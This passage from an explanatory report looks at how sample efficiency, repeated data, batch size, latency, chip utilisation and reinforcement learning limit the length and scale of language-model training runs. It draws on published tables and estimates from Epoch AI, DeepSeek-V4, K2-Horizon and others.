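Kim and colleagues estimate that standard training would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result in the last row. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion weights each, was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text. Tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens suggested that the advantage would persist with more data. The final system can also be small. A single model with 300 million weights that learned from text generated by an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

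These gains need little extra serial training time. The members of an ensemble don't depend on one another, so a developer with enough chips can train them all at once. The group's recipe makes twice as many passes over the data for each member as for a single model, which doubles the number of steps, but adding more members doesn't increase it further. Still, a fivefold gain is small beside the 340,000-fold difference between the amount of text a language model learns from and the amount a teenager does.

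### When sample efficiency costs steps

Kim's group kept the batch size fixed when they repeated data. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, tuned it together with the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes. For a model with 1.5 billion weights and a pool of 1 billion tokens, the best batch was about 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 262,000 tokens in total. Developers of models this size typically use 512 to 2,048 sequences.

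Gradient noise explains the preference for small batches. In a single pass through fresh text, noise is mostly a drawback, but when the text repeats, it also makes quirks of individual passages harder to memorise. With 512 sequences per batch, the model eventually fitted its training text better than with 64, but predicted new text worse. With only 16, the many extra steps also led to overfitting.

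Min also developed a recipe specifically for repeated text. It joins documents into new sequences on every pass, uses the same weights to read tokens and to predict them, and applies weight decay to those weights. The number of steps follows from the number of passes and the batch size:

| Recipe | Sequences per batch | Best number of passes | Steps | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 512 | 8 | 3,800 | 3.124 |
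| Original | 64 | 20 | 76,000 | 2.977 |
| Tuned for repetition | 512 | 28 | 13,400 | 3.030 |
| Tuned for repetition | 64 | 32 | 122,000 | 2.946 |

The best result takes 32 times as many steps as the first row, mostly because its batch is smaller and partly because it processes the text more often. The last two rows use similar amounts of computation, but training with the small batch takes nine times as many steps to reach its lower loss. More chips can't easily make up for the extra steps, so in these runs the network learns more from each example but learns more slowly per day.

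Repetition still helps a lot when text is scarce. With batches of 64 sequences, training repeatedly on 1 billion tokens worked as well as a single pass over roughly 6 to 8 billion.

### The 22-year training run

Min extended these trends to a model with 70 billion weights and 10 trillion distinct tokens. Under the fitted formulas, training would take 214 passes over the data in batches of 1,536 sequences (about 6.3 million tokens). Those 340 million steps, at an estimated 2.1 seconds each, would take 22.6 years on 6,144 chips. A single pass with the same batch size would take 1.6 million steps and about 39 days, so nearly all the training time would be spent on repeated data.

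Min calls the figure illustrative, and it is extremely uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 1.5 billion weights and the largest pool 3 billion tokens, so the estimate extends the trends about 47-fold in size and more than 3,000-fold in data. The formula for the number of passes is:

passes ≈ 37.6 × (weights in billions)^−0.70 × (tokens in billions)^0.51

Extrapolating this far makes the result very sensitive to small changes in an exponent. If the last exponent were 0.4 and the rest of the formula stayed the same, the result would be 77 passes and about 8 years. The formula matches its nine data points almost perfectly, but those points came from fitted loss curves, so the close match is little evidence of its accuracy at larger scales. The fit for batch size is visibly looser.

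The target is also strict. Min counts passes until the loss is within 0.001 of its lowest predicted value, and the curve is very flat by then. A developer could stop much earlier with only a slightly higher loss. Larger batches would also save time, but the loss would be somewhat higher. In the experiments, the best batch size for a short deadline was larger than the best one without a deadline.

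Making each step faster would also shorten the run. A simulation in the same paper divides the model itself among eight times as many chips, which shortens each step by a factor of 3.75. The run would then take about 6 years. Dividing the model further doesn't help, because the time spent exchanging data between chips cancels out the gain.

Getting the benefits of small batches without so many serial steps would help more. Min tried adding artificial noise to large batches, but training became unstable. In DiLoCo, groups of chips take many steps separately before combining their results. This method raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, by about 2 to 3 percentage points for the same number of serial steps, but it didn't consistently lower the loss. Min left out ensembles because they cost more to run. Since an ensemble's members train in parallel, using ensembles with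 larger batches might recover some of the lost sample efficiency in far less time.

### A proposal for human-like learning

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, by the independent writer Gwern, proposes a more radical change. It argues that today's networks memorise too readily. Training settles on the nearest set of weights that predicts the data well, and these weights combine memorised passages with many narrow shortcuts. People remember little of what they read but generalise better, perhaps because the brain has far more connections than examples to learn from.

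To imitate this, a developer would train a dense network with more than 10 trillion weights, possibly more than 100 trillion, on only about 100 million carefully chosen words. The learning rate would repeatedly rise very high and fall again. High rates would throw the weights out of solutions based on memorising (the "catapulting" of the title), and low rates would let them settle into better ones. The essay compares the hoped-for result to grokking, in which some small networks begin to generalise only after a delay.

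The essay's summary says "relatively few steps" would be enough for a test, but its main text says such models need long training that is hard to run in parallel. Both could be true because the dataset is so small. With batches of 262,000 tokens, one pass through 100 million words takes about 500 steps, and 100 passes take about 50,000. Even with 100 trillion weights, 100 passes would use about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only twice as much as the 70-billion-weight example at the start. If the method needed thousands of passes, the time per step would become the main obstacle, so the essay recommends hardware that completes each step quickly over very large clusters.

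No one has tested the idea near this scale. Some findings are consistent with it. Larger networks learn more per token, and Kim's group obtained their gains from large models, strong weight decay and repeated data. But their formula predicts that with only 200 million tokens of text, adding any number of weights beyond 1.4 billion would help very little. The proposal therefore depends on high, cyclical learning rates leading networks to a kind of solution that ordinary training doesn't reach, and the evidence for that comes mostly from small networks and artificial tasks.

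It would also be hard to refute with one large run. Gwern expects these models to perform poorly until late in training and to do badly on tests that reward memorised facts, so a failure could mean that training was too short. He suggests starting with small models and arithmetic. Researchers would set aside the rarest and hardest problems for testing, then check whether catapulted models improve on them faster than ordinary ones as training continues, even if they begin far behind.

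## How long the largest training runs take, and where projections put the limit

The largest training runs with known durations each took about three months, and no developer has attempted anything like the 22-year run that Min extrapolated for repeated text. Calculations based on hardware delays give estimates of how much larger a three-month run could become.

### Three months at very different scales

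Epoch AI publishes a table of training times for notable models:

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |

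Grok 3 used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 but trained for slightly less time, so the extra compute must have come from more chips, faster chips or better use of them. The six models in the full table that used at least 10²⁵ FLOP all trained for between 89 and 104 days.

In a separate analysis of 38 large language models released since 2020, Epoch AI found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. If that continued, runs would reach nine months around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. But the six largest runs in the table didn't get longer between 2023 and early 2025. Most of the growth seems to have come earlier, which makes the extrapolation doubtful.

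The latest entry in the table is from July 2025. Companies now keep most of these details secret, so comparable figures are missing for the closed frontier models of 2026.

### Counting the steps

Developers of open-weight models publish more. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes six models. The largest has 375 billion weights and trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in batches of 33.6 million, which gives about 449,000 steps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, and *DeepSeek-V4* gives its largest batch as 94.4 million tokens. Training with batches of that size throughout would have taken about 350,000 steps, but the real count is higher because the batch started small.

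| Model | Active weights | Tokens | Batch size (tokens) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 375B | 24 billion | 15.1 trillion | 33.6 million | 449,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | up to 94.4 million | at least 350,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | up to 75.5 million | at least 424,000 |
| A 3-billion-weight research model | 3 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2 million | 254,000 |

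The last row comes from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026). The run lasted 40 hours on 160 chips, with each step taking about 0.56 seconds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro processed 66 times as many tokens, but its minimum step count is only 1.4 times as high. Spread over 90 days, 350,000 steps could take 22 seconds each. Large runs take months mainly because each step involves far more work.

In the K2-Horizon family, the dense model with 32 billion weights took more steps (about 1.1 million) than the largest model, because it trained on more tokens (22 trillion) in smaller batches.

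Calendar time also includes interruptions. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model with 70 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens on a Swiss supercomputer. The main run used around 6 million chip-hours, not counting failures and downtime. On 4,096 chips, that would take 61 days without interruption, but the developers estimate that a realistic run would take about 90 days. So perhaps a third of such a run is spent on something other than training steps.

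Instability can also waste time. The loss of the DeepSeek-V4 models sometimes jumped during training, and going back to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. The engineers linked the jumps to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, which the small dense models used in most stability experiments don't have. Limiting the size of certain values helped, as did using slightly outdated weights to choose experts. The outdated weights slowed training by about 20% while they were in use, so the engineers used them only after a jump, and the total delay was negligible.

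### Why very long runs stop paying

Epoch AI's nine-month limit is an economic one. Suppose a developer must finish by a fixed date and can choose when to start. Starting early leaves more time for training, but starting late gives access to better chips and methods. If these improve at a continuous rate g per year, a run of T years that ends on the deadline achieves an amount of useful training proportional to:

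T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year and that algorithmic progress contributes another factor of 3 a year. The natural logarithms of these factors are 0.30 and 1.10, so g is their sum, 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

The estimate depends heavily on which improvements are included. An earlier version of the calculation in Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* put the best length for a run at about 3.55 years if only hardware improves, and at 9.1 months if developers' budgets also grow. Epoch AI later gave budget growth less weight because developers can add new chips during a run.

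*Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run*, a LessWrong post, tests the model against past runs. It argues that two of the model's assumptions are false, but still predicts that a limit of about a year will roughly hold while chips and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace. If progress slowed, longer runs would make more sense.

### The shortest possible step

Even with unlimited chips, a training step has a minimum duration, because data must pass through the layers in order and the gradient must then pass back through them. Chips can share the work within a layer, but each operation and each exchange between chips has a small delay, called latency, that adding chips can't remove.

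Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated the effect with a simplified network in which each layer contains two matrix multiplications. On an A100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020, even a tiny multiplication took about 4.5 microseconds. Communication between chips adds several more, so they assumed 9 microseconds in total. For a dense network with 100 layers and a batch of 4 million tokens, the calculation goes as follows:

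1. One step needs 100 × 2 multiplications forward and the same number back, or 400 in sequence. At 9 microseconds each, they take 3.6 milliseconds.
2. Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, enough for 2.2 billion steps.
3. At 4 million tokens per step, the network can process about 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
4. At Hoffmann's ratio of 20 tokens per weight, that is enough for a network with 440 trillion weights.
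5. Training it takes 6 × 4.4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.8 × 10¹⁵, or about 2.3 × 10³¹ FLOP.

The latency limit is roughly 10³¹ FLOP, about 66,000 times the estimate for Grok 3. If training compute kept growing 4.2-fold a year, the rate that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite, developers would reach the limit in 2032 or 2033.

### Why chips become inefficient much earlier

Well below the latency limit, chips start spending much of their time waiting for data. An H100, the successor to the A100, can do about 10¹⁵ multiplications and additions per second but read only 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its main memory. To stay busy, it must do about 300 operations for each byte it moves. Multiplying two square matrices with about 900 rows each just meets this requirement. With 90 rows, the chip does only a tenth as much work per byte and is idle most of the time.

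A developer needs more chips to finish a larger run in three months. If the batch and the layers don't grow as fast as the number of chips, each chip gets a smaller piece of every multiplication and has to exchange more data relative to the work it does.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated many ways of dividing the work and looked for the point where utilisation, the share of a chip's capacity that does useful work, fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. For dense models trained over three months, they found:

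| Assumption | Largest efficient run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| A100 chips | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| H100 chips | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| H100 chips with a tenth of the latency | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 chips with fast links across the whole cluster | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 chips with both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Ordinary H100 chips, with batch size growing faster | 3 × 10³³ |

The newer chip does slightly worse than the older one because its arithmetic speed improved more than its ability to move data. Using faster links without lowering latency, or the reverse, helps only moderately because the one left unchanged soon limits training speed.

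Actual training runs haven't yet shown the predicted decline in utilisation. Epoch AI found that utilisation rose about 10% a year across 22 models with suitable data, with a 90% interval of 0% to 20%. This is consistent with the simulation, because even Grok 3 used about a sixtieth of the compute at which utilisation should start to fall on H100s.

### Larger batches and shallower networks

The latency limit on training compute is proportional to (batch size / number of layers)². Doubling the batch size lets the network process twice as many tokens in the same time, which can support twice as many weights. Compute depends on the number of tokens times the number of weights, so it rises fourfold. Halving the number of layers has the same effect.

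The formula is therefore very sensitive to the assumed batch of 4 million tokens and depth of 100 layers. *K2-Horizon* reports 61 layers and a batch more than eight times the assumed size for its largest model. A dense network with those settings would have a latency limit about 190 times higher, or 4 × 10³³ FLOP. The larger batch doesn't seem very wasteful, since Zhang's fit gives a critical batch size of roughly 30 million tokens for a run of this length, though this extrapolates far beyond the fit's data.

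Whether batches can keep growing matters even more. In their main scenario, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume batch size grows as compute to the power 1/6. The last row of the table uses a power of 0.33, from a 2024 study by DeepSeek. Zhang's fit implies a power between these two, about 0.24, if data and weights grow together.

Training smaller models on more tokens per weight lowers the limit on training compute. The number of tokens that fit in three months stays the same, but each token trains fewer weights. If a developer uses 20 times Hoffmann's ratio, as some recently have, the limit falls 20-fold, to about 10³⁰ FLOP in the original example.

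The simplified network leaves out some operations, and the simulation assumes that chips never fail and that every expert in a sparse model gets an equal share of tokens, so real runs would become inefficient somewhat earlier. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say that their simple formulas could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100.

### Reinforcement learning has less to learn from

So far this section has covered pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning and its ability to carry out tasks. The model attempts a problem, and a program or another model scores the result. Training then makes the steps of successful attempts more likely.

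A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit of information, which it does when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, each score provides an average of 0.08 bits. With ordinary text, at a loss of 2 nats, each token provides about 2.9 bits that the model couldn't predict, or 29,000 bits over 10,000 tokens. Much of that is noise, but a 10,000-token attempt scored only at the end still gives the model far less to learn from.

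*DeepSeek-V4* describes training with GRPO, a method that compares several attempts at the same problem. An attempt counts as good if it scores above the group's average, so the model learns nothing when every attempt gets the same score. If each of 16 attempts has a 1% chance of success, all of them fail 85% of the time. Developers therefore need problems that the model can sometimes solve, and have to replace them as it improves.

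One remedy is to give more detailed feedback. DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to train specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding. It then trained a single model, on text that model had written itself, to match the specialists' probabilities for every possible next token. This gives feedback on each token instead of one score per attempt, but it can only pass on skills the specialists already have.

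### Long attempts make long steps

In pretraining, a network can process all the tokens in a passage at once because the text already exists. In reinforcement learning, it has to generate tokens one at a time, and each new token requires another pass through all the layers.

By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figures, a forward pass through 100 layers takes at least 1.8 milliseconds. A 100,000-token attempt therefore takes at least three minutes, about 50,000 times as long as the shortest possible pretraining step. If every step waited for such an attempt, at most 44,000 steps would fit in three months. At a more typical 50 tokens per second, the attempt would take 33 minutes and about 3,900 steps would fit. Attempts that involve running software or searching the web can take longer.

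More chips allow more attempts at once, but they can't make a single long attempt much faster. Developers can start new attempts before the current ones finish, but the model then learns partly from attempts made by an older version of itself.

Developers can also train several skills in parallel. *K2-Horizon* describes separate experts for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. The developers combined the experts' weights into one model in a few minutes, and most of the gains survived. For the largest model, reinforcement learning took 4.7 days along its longest chain of stages, and learning from example solutions then took 8.6 days. The total of 13.3 days after pretraining was almost the same as the 13.2 days for a model with 3.7 billion weights, one-hundredth the size.

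Reinforcement learning can take much longer. The longest run in Epoch AI's table lasted 296 days and trained OpenAI Five to play the video game Dota 2. It used less than a quarter of GPT-3's compute but took almost 20 times as long.

### How well reinforcement learning scales

A pessimistic argument from late 2025 starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. One shows how o1's score on a mathematics competition rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other shows how it rose with the compute the model used to think about each problem. Roughly 100 times as much thinking compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, but the same increase in training compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times as much compute.

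Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because reinforcement learning started as a tiny share of it. But xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. When the two are equal, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5.

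The argument concerns learning speed per FLOP. It relies on charts with unlabelled axes and on one type of test. One company's methods at one point in time also can't show how efficient reinforcement learning could become.

In 2025 Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 chip-hours to compare methods of reinforcement learning for language models. Each method's performance followed an S-shaped curve as compute increased, eventually levelling off. Some choices raised the final level, while others mainly changed how quickly the model approached it. With their best recipe, they could predict the result of a 100,000-chip-hour run from its early stages. Reinforcement learning can therefore scale predictably, but once performance levels off, more steps won't help much and a developer needs a better method or better problems.

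### What progress can reveal

If larger networks needed far more steps, developers should find it hard to train them in the usual three months. The two DeepSeek-V4 models allow a rough test. Pro has over five times as many weights in total as Flash, and trained on almost the same number of tokens, probably in fewer steps. *DeepSeek-V4* reports their scores before reinforcement learning:

| Test | V3.2 (671 billion weights) | V4-Flash (284 billion) | V4-Pro (1.6 trillion) |
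|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Parametric (factual knowledge) | 27.1 | 33.9 | 62.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |

Pro did better than Flash on all three, with by far the largest gap on factual knowledge. The larger network apparently learned more per step and per token, as the larger networks did in Kaplan's 2020 experiments with small models. It also used nearly four times as much computation per token, so these results are weak evidence about learning speed per FLOP.

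*K2-Horizon* makes a more controlled comparison of four models, with 3.7 billion to 36 billion weights, all trained on the same 22 trillion tokens with settings adjusted to suit each size. After rescaling, the four loss curves were nearly identical. If the larger models had become stuck partway through, their curves should have had a different shape. However, the comparison covers only a tenfold range of sizes, and the curves could also be similar if all four models learned more slowly than they could have.

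Progress from one generation to the next is harder to interpret. V4-Flash beat V3.2 on two of the three tests in the table with less than half as many weights, but DeepSeek had also changed the architecture, the data and the optimizer, which was now mostly Muon. Any of these changes could have caused the improvement.

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency combine such changes into one number, the factor by which the compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year. Epoch AI's central estimate is 3, with an interval from 2 to 6. Over five years, the low end would reduce the compute needed 32-fold, and the high end almost 7,800-fold. Even an exact figure wouldn't show how much of the reduction came from faster learning, because cleaner data or a more efficient attention layer can also reduce compute.

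Continued progress therefore rules out a bottleneck severe enough to stop improvement, but not a milder one, because a developer could make up for slow learning by buying more chips or improving the data. A slowdown also wouldn't prove that learning speed was the cause.

### Chips, power and data

Latency isn't yet the main constraint, because extra chips still shorten training. GPT-4 and Grok 3 took about the same time to train despite a 17-fold difference in compute. Other resources seem likely to run short before latency becomes the limit. The table below estimates what a three-month run would need if each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The power estimates use the 560 watts per chip that *Apertus* assumes, and the cost estimates use the 2024 rental price of $3.50 an hour from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph.

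| | Grok 3's compute | H100 efficiency limit | Latency limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2.3 × 10³¹ |
| Chips | 110,000 | 6.3 million | 7.3 billion |
| Power | 62 megawatts | 3.6 gigawatts | 4.1 terawatts |
| Rental cost | $0.9 billion | $49 billion | $56 trillion |
| Tokens at Hoffmann's ratio | 34 trillion | 260 trillion | 8,800 trillion |

The run in the last column would take more electricity than all the world's power stations produce on average. Even that estimate is too optimistic, because it assumes full efficiency, whereas chips near the latency limit would be idle much of the time. Better chips will reduce the power and cost, but they would have to improve enormously before latency became the main obstacle to pretraining. A run at the efficiency limit, which is closer, would be extremely expensive but physically possible, and slow movement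 of data between chips could start to matter at that size.

Data may run short sooner. The H100 efficiency limit corresponds to 260 trillion tokens, almost six times as many as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used. Developers already create some of their own text, and *K2-Horizon* reports about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining. Synthetic text could relieve the shortage if models learn as much from it as from new human writing. If developers have to repeat existing text instead, they may need smaller batches and many more passes, as in Min's experiments. Runs would then take longer, and learning speed could become a constraint at a scale where the hardware would still allow faster training.
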